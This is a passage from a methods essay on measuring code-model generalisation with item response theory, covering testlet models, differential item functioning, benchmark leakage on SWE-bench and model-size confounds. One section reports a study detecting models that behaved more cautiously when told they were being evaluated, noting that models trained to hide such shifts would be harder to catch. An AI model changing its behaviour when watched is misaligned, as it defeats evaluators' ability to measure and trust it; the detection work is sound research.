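**Fit a testlet model.** A testlet is a cluster of linked items. The Rasch version of a testlet model gives each test taker an extra strength or weakness, γ, on each cluster:

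P(X = 1 | θ, γ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + γ − b)))

If γ has a standard deviation of 0.5, a model one standard deviation above average on a cluster has a 62 per cent chance of solving an item in it, when its general ability alone would give it a 50 per cent chance. The estimated variance of γ measures how strongly the items in a cluster are linked, and the standard errors account for this link.

A testlet model adds a quantity for every combination of test taker and cluster, which is difficult to estimate with few test takers or small clusters. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* uses a testlet model for language models that grade students' answers. A code study would need the kind of simulated recovery check described earlier.

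Testlet models suit items from one repository better than they suit the chains in Multi-step SWE. They use a single γ for all the steps in a chain, but a serious bug in step 3 affects only that step and later ones.

**Each cluster can be given one score.** The physics researchers combined linked questions into single items with several score levels and fitted a graded response model. Christensen and colleagues compared combining items with deleting them in the hyperactivity ratings, and found that combining gave the best fit and kept the most information. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, which applies the method to university grades, combines each flagged pair, recalculates Q3, and repeats until no pair exceeds the cut-off.

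Combining a cluster's items into one score hides differences between them, as well as any faulty items. It also leaves fewer scores to analyse. The 94 translation tasks in the example would become nine or ten scores, and Multi-step SWE's 574 steps would become 69. If a chain counted as solved only when every step passed, 38 of those 69 scores would be zero for all nine models. Counting the steps passed in each chain would keep more information.

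**Dropping near-duplicates** so that one item per cluster remains is simple and needs no new model, but it can waste a lot of data. In the translation example, it would leave nine or ten tasks, while keeping all 94 and allowing for the links would give an effective number of 34. If the residual correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.2, the effective number would be about 10, so dropping the extra tasks would lose almost nothing. The analyst should choose which tasks to keep before looking at the results, and check that they still cover the intended kinds of work.

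When cross-validation leaves out random items, other items from the same repository can reveal which agents do well there. Leaving out the whole repository prevents this. The analyst estimates each agent's ability from the other repositories, then checks how well these estimates predict the agents' ranking on the one left out. Resampling whole repositories also gives more realistic standard errors than resampling single items.

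This method needs no assumptions about the form of the dependence, but it needs enough clusters. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories, so the results could depend heavily on one or two of them. Linked items must also be in the same cluster. If two repositories share a faulty test program, leaving out only one of them will not remove the link.

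## Checking whether tasks are equally unseen for every model

Whether a task is held out depends on the model's training. If one model's pretraining data included code translation and another's did not, a translation test measures a trained skill in the first model and generalisation in the second.

Niu and colleagues used a deduplication tool to keep each split's evaluation data out of the fine-tuning data. They also report that the pretraining datasets of CodeT5 and PLBART do not overlap with the evaluation tasks' source datasets. The pretraining data could still include evaluation code, since two datasets with different names can contain the same GitHub code.

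Tk-Instruct had more direct exposure, because its original training included several code tasks, some of them code-to-text. With intra-type training, it beat CodeT5 on only one of the four held-out sets, code-to-text (9.18 BLEU against 8.35). Niu and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on natural language, but its earlier training on code-to-text tasks would explain the result equally well.

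Outsiders can't run even these checks on most current models, because developers don't disclose the training data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) argues that a benchmark may measure different things in different models, because developers fine-tune the models to different degrees and on different data.

Unequal exposure can undermine a claim of generalisation even when a one-factor model fits perfectly, because factor analysis and Q3 can't detect an advantage that all the items share. Suppose that models' true generalisation abilities have a standard deviation of 1, and that half the models had training that makes every held-out item 0.8 units easier for them. Exposure then accounts for 14 per cent of the variance in the estimated θ. If the training makes the items 2 units easier, exposure accounts for half the variance.

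### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Measurement invariance holds when models of the same ability have the same chance of success on every item, whichever group they belong to:

P(X = 1 | θ, group) = P(X = 1 | θ)

An item that violates this condition has differential item functioning (DIF). A gap between the groups' pass rates does not establish DIF, because one group may be more able.

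DIF is uniform when the item's difficulty differs between groups but its discrimination does not. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for unexposed models and −0.8 for exposed ones. The units are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so exposure multiplies the odds by 2.2 at every ability. DIF is non-uniform when the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. This would happen if exposed models recalled the solution half the time and otherwise solved the item as usual:

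| Ability θ | Unexposed | Exposed, 0.8 logits easier | Exposed, recalls the solution half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Recall adds 2.2 logits to the weakest model's log-odds of success here, but only 0.8 to the strongest model's. In a two-parameter fit, this effect would appear as lower difficulty and lower discrimination in the exposed group. Memorised solutions probably cause non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF) more often than uniform DIF, because they help most on items the model could not have solved otherwise.

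### Choosing groups and testing items

Models can be grouped by whether their training cut-off falls before or after an item's release, so the groups change from item to item. A later cut-off shows only that exposure was possible, and models with later cut-offs also tend to be better in other ways. Grouping by model family can reveal differences in training data, but if all the exposed models come from one family, their advantage on an item may be due to some other trait of the family.

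Known exposure is best, and a rotated design provides it, because the researcher decides which models train on which task.

When there is no obvious way to group the models, an analyst can look for groups in the results. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places each model and each item in a two-dimensional space, where a model does better on items close to it. Models that cluster near the same items may have trained on similar data, or they may just share a strength.

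The test itself works as follows:

1. Choose anchor items, which the analyst assumes are equally difficult for both groups at the same ability.
2. Fit an item response model in which each item has one difficulty for everyone, but the groups may differ in average ability.
3. For one suspect item, add a term δ that applies only to exposed models, so that their chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b + δ))). Fit the model again.
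4. Double the increase in the log-likelihood. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the item's discrimination may also differ between groups, the threshold is 5.99.
5. Repeat for the other suspect items, and correct for the number of tests.

Testing 500 sound items at the 5 per cent level would produce about 25 false alarms without a correction for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

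Few benchmarks have enough models to test single items this way. Detecting an advantage of 0.8 logits four times out of five would take about 98 independent models in each group, even if every model's ability were known and close to the item's difficulty. With 20 models in each group, the chance of detecting it is about 24 per cent. A Bonferroni correction for 500 tests raises the requirement to about 280 models per group.

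Testing the average advantage over a set of suspect items is more realistic. With 20 models per group, 50 suspect items and 50 anchors, the standard error of that average is about 0.2 logits, even if models' relative strength on the two sets varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average advantage of 0.8 would be easy to detect.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied such a test to translated benchmarks. About 100 models attempted the same items in every language, and the language versions were the groups compared. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, an average of 48.3 per cent of the other items in a mathematics benchmark differed in difficulty from the English version, as did 31.8 per cent in a version of MMLU. The average shifts were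 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively.

Translating an item can shift its difficulty by more than 0.8 logits, so a shift of that size is not by itself evidence of memorisation. This finding comes from items that are not code, and the comparison was not between groups of models. If an item's prompt suits one model family's usual format, the item could have differential item functioning (DIF) even though no model had seen it.

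### When every item has leaked

DIF tests compare an item with the other items, so they have a serious blind spot. If one group has seen all the held-out items and each is 0.8 logits easier as a result, then

θ − b + 0.8 = (θ + 0.8) − b

The fit gives every exposed model 0.8 logits of extra ability, and no item stands out.

A partial leak can be even more misleading. Suppose exposed models have seen 90 of 100 items, and the analyst uses all 100 as anchors. The fit overestimates the exposed group's ability by about 0.72 logits. The leaked items then look only 0.08 logits easier for that group, while the ten clean items look 0.72 logits harder, so the analyst would flag the clean items as unfair.

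Researchers who study people face the same problem. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* tested ratings of autism symptoms by first using all the other items as anchors for each item in turn, then keeping the items without DIF as the final anchors. *Assessing measurement equivalence of the Danish and Dutch Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire* also selected anchors from the data, and required both a significant result and a minimum effect size before calling an item biased. These procedures can work when most items are sound. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* describes related "purification" methods that repeatedly revise the anchor set, and warns that anchors with DIF can give misleading results. In the example with 90 leaked items, purification would discard the ten clean ones.

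According to *Anchor Point Selection*, researchers cannot check in real data whether anchor selection worked. The case for an anchor task must therefore rest on outside knowledge, such as when the task was written and who could have read it.

Items written after every model's training cut-off are the best protection against leaked solutions. Suppose the exposed and unexposed groups each solve 50 per cent of the new items, but the exposed group solves 69 per cent of the old ones and the unexposed group 50 per cent. The exposed group's 0.8-logit advantage is then limited to the old items. New items must not depend on recent changes to a library, because models with later cut-offs may know about those changes. New items also stop being useful as anchors once newer models train on them.

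Items from private code could also serve as anchors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public items in SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The benchmark also has items from private repositories. If the same models improved much less on comparable private items, exposure would plausibly explain some of the public gain.

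Writing new items is not enough to test cross-task generalisation. A translation problem written yesterday still belongs to a familiar task if the model was trained on other translation problems. Detecting an advantage from training on a task requires anchor items from other tasks that both groups of models were trained on equally, or that neither was trained on. For most commercial models, only their developers could identify such tasks.

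### Person-fit statistics

Person fit measures how unusual one model's pattern of results is, given its estimated ability. Unlike DIF, which describes an item that behaves differently for a group, person fit doesn't require groups, so it can help when only one model has seen some of the items.

A common statistic, l_z, is the standardised log-likelihood of the model's results. The log-likelihood is the sum of log P for each item solved and log(1 − P) for each item failed, where P is the predicted chance of success. Standardising it means subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation. A large negative l_z means that this pattern of successes and failures is improbable under the predictions.

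Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance on each of two easy items and a 10 per cent chance on each of two hard ones. Solving the easy items and failing the hard ones gives an l_z of 0.7. Failing the easy items and solving the hard ones gives −6.0, although the model has solved two items in both cases. A code model that had memorised the solutions to a few hard items might show a milder version of the second pattern.

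Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z could detect models that had changed their behaviour. They used 196 items from HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which models score higher by refusing harmful requests. In the altered runs, a system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the cut-off so that 10 per cent of 171 unaltered models fell below it, which gives the test a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

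| Where the model changed its behaviour | Altered runs flagged |
|---|---|
| One category of request | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Like DIF, person fit can miss a change that affects every item. When a model became more cautious on every request, its estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits, and its results usually looked normal for that higher ability. Comparing the new estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught 84 per cent of these runs. That comparison is unlikely to help with code models whose first public version had already been trained on the benchmark.

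The items are safety questions, so the detection rates may not carry over to code. The models were also following an explicit instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to hide such changes to be harder to detect. If most models in the pool have memorised the same hard code item, the fit will assign it a low difficulty, and solving it will not look unusual.

### Evidence of memorisation in code benchmarks

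The most direct evidence comes from asking models for information they should not have. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked the models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the real solution.

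| Source of issues | Correct file, range over models | Highest five-token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| More recent issues, same repositories | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular repositories | below 53% | 13.9% |

The pattern remained when Liang and colleagues removed issues that mention a file path or an import statement. They also gave eight models the code just before each change in SWE-bench Verified. The models reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 11.7 to 31.6 per cent of items, with Claude 4 Opus highest.

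The exact matches are difficult to interpret because there is no comparison with code that the models could not have seen. Some changes are short enough to guess. The other results do have comparisons, but these are imperfect too:

- SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection, so its issues may be clearer and the right file easier to infer.
- The "more recent" issues mostly date from after SWE-bench's own cut-off, not the models' training cut-offs, so some models may have seen them as well.
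- Liang and colleagues compared repository sizes for some of their benchmarks but not for the seven other repositories, where finding the right file may be harder.

Ranking these sources by accuracy gives broadly the same order for all ten models. A DIF analysis comparing the models might therefore find little, even if every model had memorised much of the benchmark, because DIF tests whether items are *equally* unseen. Items that all models have seen can still rank the models fairly, but they can't support a claim about performance on unseen work.

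Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the repositories and measured how often agents still solved the issues. They reworded the issue, consistently renamed files and identifiers, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fix without changing what it did. Each agent used the same scaffold on the original and altered versions of SWE-bench Verified:

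| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not reported | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue alone made almost no difference to the two GPT models, so whatever advantage they had came mainly from the repository. Scores also fell by different amounts across models, as expected if their exposure was unequal. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly above GPT 5.1 on the original repositories and slightly below it on the altered ones, though both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

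Renaming may instead lower scores by making code harder for anyone to understand. For example, one change replaced QuerySet, a descriptive name for a set of database results, with LedgerSuite. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues created after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27 per cent) both with and without the changes. This is good evidence against a large general increase in difficulty, but the counts are small. A loss as large in logits as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have reduced the number solved to about 13, and chance could hide some of that difference.

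When names were altered, the agent took 76 per cent more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8 per cent more on the new issues, which further supports this. Altered names seem to require some extra actions everywhere, and many more in repositories the model already knows.

Chen and colleagues also had experts reveal each issue to the models piece by piece, without any code, and judge whether the models supplied details missing from the prompt. For every model, more than 65 per cent of items showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18 per cent involved recall of the actual patch or tests. The weaker evidence includes naming an affected file, which a model might do from general knowledge of the project. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* concludes that the benchmark is no longer suitable for measuring frontier models' progress.

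Similar evidence exists for question answering, one of CrossCodeBench's held-out types. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), models answered questions about whole repositories, and some answers nearly copied accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions. Accuracy fell substantially when models were prompted to ignore what they already knew. That instruction may also have discouraged them from using ordinary programming knowledge, so memorisation may not explain the whole fall.

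### Memory of an item or knowledge of a repository?

A model may do well on Django issues because it remembers the fixes, or because it knows how Django works. Comparing exposed models with unexposed ones of equal ability, as measured on suitable anchors, could separate these explanations:

| Source of the advantage | Old issues, familiar repositories | New issues, familiar repositories | New issues, other repositories |
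|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of particular fixes | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge of the repositories | Yes | Yes | No |

Liang and colleagues' results suggest both knowledge of the repositories and memory of particular fixes. For naming the right file, the highest accuracy falls by 8 points from SWE-bench Verified to more recent issues in the same repositories, and by at least another 15 in other repositories. Most of that gap is consistent with knowledge of the repositories. For reproducing functions, the fall is 16.7 points from old to more recent issues in the same repositories, and only another 4.3 in other repositories. That pattern looks more like memory of particular fixes.

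A model's knowledge of a repository would inflate an estimate of how well it handles unfamiliar code. An analyst who wants to measure generalisation should therefore choose new items from repositories that are about equally unfamiliar to all the models. Knowledge of a repository is still useful, for example to a developer who works on Django, so the analyst should report results on well-known repositories separately.

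## Finding out what the shared factor is

Suppose that one factor explains most of the agreement between held-out tasks, that few items share anything beyond it, and that the tasks are about equally new to every model. The factor could be an ability to generalise, but it could also be general strength at code, or reflect little more than how large the models are. These explanations make different predictions:

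| If the factor mainly reflects | Among models of the same size | Scores on trained tasks | Broader training at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Unseen tasks barely agree on which models are better | Rise with size too | Changes little |
| General strength at code | Unseen tasks still agree | Explain all the agreement between unseen tasks | Raises scores on trained and unseen tasks together |
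| Ability to generalise | Unseen tasks still agree | Leave some of that agreement unexplained | Raises scores on unseen tasks by more than trained-task scores predict |

### Why a wide range of sizes raises every correlation

Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any two tasks will correlate in a pool of small and large models. Suppose that size affects scores on two tasks equally, and that among models of the same size the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a pool of similar-sized models, where size differences contribute a standard deviation of only 5 points, the scores correlate at 5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.20. If size differences contribute 20 points instead, the correlation rises to 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.80. A one-factor model would fit many tasks like these perfectly, with size as the factor.

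A CrossCodeBench study that added smaller and larger versions of its models would have this problem. Niu and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of model size.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns measured the effect of model size using leaderboard data. The data cover 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. None of the subtasks requires writing code.

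For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. Subtracting these predictions from the scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounts for about a quarter of the average correlation. Some of the rest could come from other aspects of scale that a parameter count doesn't capture, such as the amount of training data.

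### The structured capabilities model

An ordinary factor model explains scores by abilities and error alone. Kearns's structured capabilities model also lets size influence each ability:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Here w is the effect of size on that ability. Scores then depend on the abilities through an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing, like the one in the three-parameter item response model.

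When Kearns fitted an ordinary linear factor model, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks share, and size explained 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size, and that it is shown to be illusory when size is included.

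The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. The structured model gave almost the same shares, at 41, 36 and 14 per cent. So changing the shape of the curve, rather than adding size, split the dominant factor into smaller ones. Those smaller factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind them. And if size explains 47 per cent of the dominant factor, it leaves more than half of that factor unexplained.

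The fit statistics are also mixed. Adding size to the S-shaped version lowered the AIC by 3,295, so size clearly helps explain the scores. But χ² rose by 580 for 14 extra degrees of freedom, which come from requiring size to affect the subtasks only through the five factors in the model. The rise suggests that size also affects some subtasks directly, though with 4,395 models even small direct effects would produce a large χ².

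### Whether to control for size

Reading and spelling scores correlate strongly among children aged 6 to 12, partly because older children are better at both. A teacher who wants to know whether good readers in one class are also good spellers should remove the effect of age. But 12-year-olds do read better than 6-year-olds, and a measure of reading ability that left out this difference would be strange.

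The same applies to models. A developer whose hardware limits them to models of about 30 billion parameters wants to know whether scores on one task predict scores on another among models of that size. A correlation from comparing 1-billion-parameter models with 100-billion-parameter ones doesn't help much. Controlling for size also makes sense when the claim is that a training method, and not just a larger model, produced better generalisation.

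The main argument against controlling for size is that larger models may do better because they generalise better. Controlling for size would then remove part of the ability the analyst wants to measure. It would also make the remaining scores less reliable. If true ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in a score, and size explains half of the variance in ability, controlling for size lowers the score's reliability from 80 to 67 per cent.

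Parameter counts are also unavailable for most commercial models. It therefore seems best to report correlations with and without adjusting for size, and to check them among models of similar size where possible. Comparing differently trained versions of the same base model avoids the problem because they are all the same size.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

If a factor represents a broad ability, estimates of it from some tasks should predict performance on others. Kearns tested this by leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the omitted subtask in the lower-scoring 80 per cent of models, and used it to predict the scores of the top 20 per cent.

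| Prediction from | Average squared error on the top 20 per cent |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the improvement came from one subtask, which tested reasoning about sequences of events.

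The structured model predicted performance on every subtask better than parameter count did, so the subtasks share something beyond the effect of size. But they all use multiple-choice questions from the same collection, so part of the shared factor may be skill with that format.

Ge and colleagues made a harder prediction with coding agents, leaving out a whole benchmark. They worked with SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, in which agents make software run faster. The procedure was:

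1. Fit a Rasch model to three benchmarks, giving each language model and each scaffold its own ability and each item a difficulty.
2. Describe each item by numerical features. In the most accurate version, language models rated properties such as the complexity of the solution and the specialist knowledge required.
3. Learn to predict an item's difficulty from these features.
4. Predict difficulties for the fourth benchmark and combine them with the abilities from step 1 to get each agent's chance of success on each item.

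They measured accuracy by AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Prediction method | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's average success rate on the other benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Abilities plus difficulties predicted from ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Item response model fitted to all the results | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The predictions clearly beat the baseline but fall well short of the fitted model. This gap partly reflects errors in the predicted difficulties, so it doesn't measure how much abilities differ between benchmarks. An agent might be as good at speeding up software as at fixing bugs, but the predictions would still be poor if the ratings didn't reflect which GSO items were hard.

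The 0.91 figures are also too high to be a fair target, because that model was fitted to the same results it predicts. When Ge and colleagues hid random results within a benchmark and predicted them, their method reached 0.870 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.810 on GSO. They fitted each benchmark separately for this test, so the comparison is approximate, but using 0.810 as the target shrinks the GSO gap from 0.169 to 0.067.

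#### How difficulty alone can produce a high AUC

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and all the models have the same ability, each solving 90 per cent of the easy items and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy item and failure on every hard one gives an AUC of 0.90, because 90 per cent of successes are on easy items and 90 per cent of failures are on hard ones.

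Real coding benchmarks behave similarly. Ge and colleagues predicted the results of new combinations of model and scaffold. Using only the share of other agents that had solved each item, they achieved an AUC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.839 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Adding the abilities of the new agent's model and scaffold raised the AUC to 0.930 and 0.923.

To test whether an ability carries over between benchmarks, an analyst should compare agents on the same item. For each item in the new benchmark, the analyst takes every pair of agents in which one succeeded and the other failed, and counts how often the successful agent also had the higher ability estimate based on the other benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time, and item difficulty can't affect the result. The analyst then repeats the count with abilities estimated from other items in the new benchmark. If the two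 figures are close, the benchmarks rank agents in much the same way.

Even this comparison is too easy when the agents differ greatly in ability. On the scale that Ge and colleagues fitted to all four benchmarks, language-model abilities run from −5.01 for GPT-3.5 to 3.66 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a scaffold whose ability is zero, GPT-3.5 would have about a 2 per cent chance of solving a SWE-bench Verified item of average difficulty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a 99 per cent chance. Almost any coding task would rank them correctly. Comparing agents with similar overall success rates is more informative, because a general factor has to do more than separate old models from new ones.

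### What training should do to an ability

Separate skills can also rise together across a pool of models because developers improve many of them at once. Training a model on some tasks and testing it on others therefore gives more direct evidence of generalisation than correlations do.

Under the Rasch model, a rise in ability increases the log-odds of success by the same number of logits on every item. If training a language model on other tasks raises its ability by 1 logit, its success rate should rise from 50 to 73 per cent on one item and from 12 to 27 per cent on a harder one. A single change in ability therefore explains both the 23-point gain and the 15-point gain. If both items had gained 15 points, the harder one would have improved by 1 logit and the easier one by about 0.6.

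These figures apply to single items, not to averages over items of varying difficulty. Suppose half the items in a task start at 88 per cent and half at 12 per cent. An increase of 1 logit raises them to 95 and 27 per cent, so the average rises from 50 to only 61 per cent. An analyst who expected 73 per cent might wrongly conclude that the training had helped less on this task. This is another reason to publish results for individual items.

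Comparing two models can test whether the shared factor is a single ability. In one model, training shifts ability by the same amount on every task, while in the other the shift can differ between tasks. If the second model doesn't predict new results better than the first, a single ability is a reasonable explanation. Both models should be fitted to results from several training runs with different random seeds, because otherwise a lucky run can look like an effect of the training data.

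### The CrossCodeBench experiment on training scope

Niu and colleagues held out the bug-fixing category, varied which other tasks the model trained on, and measured BLEU on the nine bug-fixing tasks. The only rewriting task left among the generation tasks was mutant generation, which adds small faults to working code.

| Training tasks | Number of tasks | Maximum examples used | BLEU | Share of gap closed |
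|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other generation tasks, no rewriting | 43 | 430,000 | 28.22 | −37% |
| Mutant generation only | 1 | 10,000 | 43.41 | 9% |
| All generation tasks | 44 | 440,000 | 48.33 | 24% |
| Other types only | 163 | 1,630,000 | 53.74 | 40% |
| Other types and generation, no rewriting | 206 | 2,060,000 | 57.13 | 51% |
| Everything except bug fixing | 207 | 2,070,000 | 61.89 | 65% |

The numbers of tasks and examples are calculated from the benchmark's task counts and its limit of 10,000 training examples per task. The paper instead lists the full dataset sizes, which go up to 50.9 million examples. The last column compares each score with 40.51, the score for copying the input, and 73.41, the score for a model trained directly on bug fixing.

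BLEU more than doubles from the lowest score, 28.22, to the highest, but part of this increase may come from learning to keep most of the input rather than from better generalisation through broader training. In bug fixing, returning the code almost unchanged earns a high BLEU score, and the lowest score is well below what copying achieves. The 43 generation tasks without rewriting all turn text into code or code into text, so a model trained only on them may have learned to write something new. Mutant generation teaches a model to return code almost unchanged.

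Variety and amount of data also increase together. Training on everything except bug fixing, instead of on all generation tasks, raises BLEU by 13.56 points, but it also adds 163 tasks and up to 1.63 million examples. Longer training, or one added task that resembles bug fixing, could also explain the improvement. Niu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than whether it comes from the same type of task, but the experiment can't establish this either.

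Two comparisons avoid most of this problem. Adding mutant generation to the other generation tasks increases the data by about 2 per cent but raises BLEU by 20.11 points. Adding it to the set of 206 tasks increases the data by about half a per cent and raises BLEU by 4.76 points. Such small amounts of extra data can't plausibly explain these gains, so the kind of task matters. The gain is much smaller when the model has already trained on many other types of task, perhaps because it also learns to preserve much of the input from tasks such as translation.

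Another experiment in the paper offers a little evidence for variety. The researchers held out translation, kept the same 122 training tasks, and varied the number of examples from each. Performance improved at first, but BLEU fell when the limit rose from 10,000 to 20,000 examples per task, so more data from the same tasks had stopped helping. The bug-fixing experiment held out a different category and used mostly smaller training sets, so its results might still depend on volume.

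A better experiment would fix the total number of examples and training steps. One model could train on 40 tasks with 10,000 examples each, and another on 160 tasks with 2,500 each. Repeating this with several random selections of tasks would show whether variety helps in general or one influential task produced the gain. The evaluation would also need several kinds of held-out tasks, since a gain in bug fixing alone could reflect a single narrow skill. It should also run the repaired programs to see whether they work, because the 1-logit calculation applies to probabilities of success, and a BLEU score is not a probability.

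### Whether gains carry over between kinds of code work

Newer experiments cover several kinds of work and score most of them by running code. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models trained to resolve SWE-bench-style issues. They built three new tasks, each with 359 items, from Django, the web framework that supplies 46 per cent of the items in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks were to write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written method, and repair a broken one. The team also used 341 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and ran all these tests without an agent scaffold.

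If training on issues had raised a general coding ability, scores on other work in the same repository should have risen too. Compared with the models they started from, the seven trained models changed as follows:

| Test | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a method | 6 | 1 |
| Completing a method | 1 | 6 |
| Repairing a method | 1 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, because each model had one attempt per item. Four of the seven models also share a base model. But the gains on SWE-bench were large. Skywork-SWE, for example, rose from 7.0 to 38.0 per cent, or about 2.1 logits if all items were equally difficult. The same increase in a general ability would have raised its score on repairing methods from 47.4 to about 88 per cent, but the score fell to 41.8 per cent. Allowing for varied item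 difficulty would reduce the expected gain but wouldn't turn it into a loss.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each of the three Django tasks separately. All six trained models improved on the task they had trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 percentage points. On tasks they hadn't trained on, performance fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

Output format explains part of this. Formatting or parsing errors caused 47.2 per cent of the failures on items that a model had solved before issue training but failed afterwards. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9 to 5.9 per cent at writing methods, largely because it wrapped its code in tags that the grading program couldn't read. Two of the seven models often ignored the required format. The other five lost only 1.6 points on average on the Django tasks, so their results are closer to no transfer than to real harm.

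These results are evidence against the training having raised a general coding ability, but they don't rule out that one exists. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may teach a model one workflow without changing its general ability. All the trained models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than current frontier models, whose developers train them on many kinds of work at once.

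#### Agreement that comes from the scaffold

Shibaev and colleagues also gave the method-writing task to two of the issue-trained models and their base models inside the same agent scaffold, with a limit of ten steps:

| Model | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| Same model after issue training | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
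| Same model after issue training | 5.9% | 24.5% |

Issue training appears to transfer very well to writing methods when the models use the scaffold. Without the scaffold, the larger model gains only 2.5 points and the smaller one's score drops sharply. The large base model can clearly write many of these methods, so its low score with the scaffold is mostly due to trouble using the tools within ten steps. The issue-trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 63.5 per cent when given 75 steps, which also suggests that the ten-step limit had lowered its score.

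Scores on two agent benchmarks can correlate because both depend on skill with the scaffold, even if the benchmarks involve different kinds of programming. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem when hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel. A single factor across agent benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of a general coding ability unless the same models' scores also correlate when the tasks are given in another format.

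Shibaev and colleagues' tests of eight commercial models are a small example of that check, since all the Django tasks ran without a scaffold. The correlations calculated from their published scores are 0.61 between writing and completing methods, 0.50 between writing and repairing them, and 0.37 between completing and repairing them. These positive correlations are consistent with a general factor, but with only eight models they are very imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored within 2 points of each other on writing and completing methods, but GPT-5 repaired 79.7 per cent of the broken methods and Gemini 3 Pro only 61.0 per cent, a difference too large to be chance. Repair therefore seems to require something that the other two tasks do not.

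### Explaining, writing and testing code

Changing the information a model has about a problem also provides evidence for separate skills. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models contest problems and asked each model to explain how to solve the problem, write a program that solved it, and generate test inputs that exposed every incorrect program human contestants had submitted. Another language model graded the explanations against the official ones.

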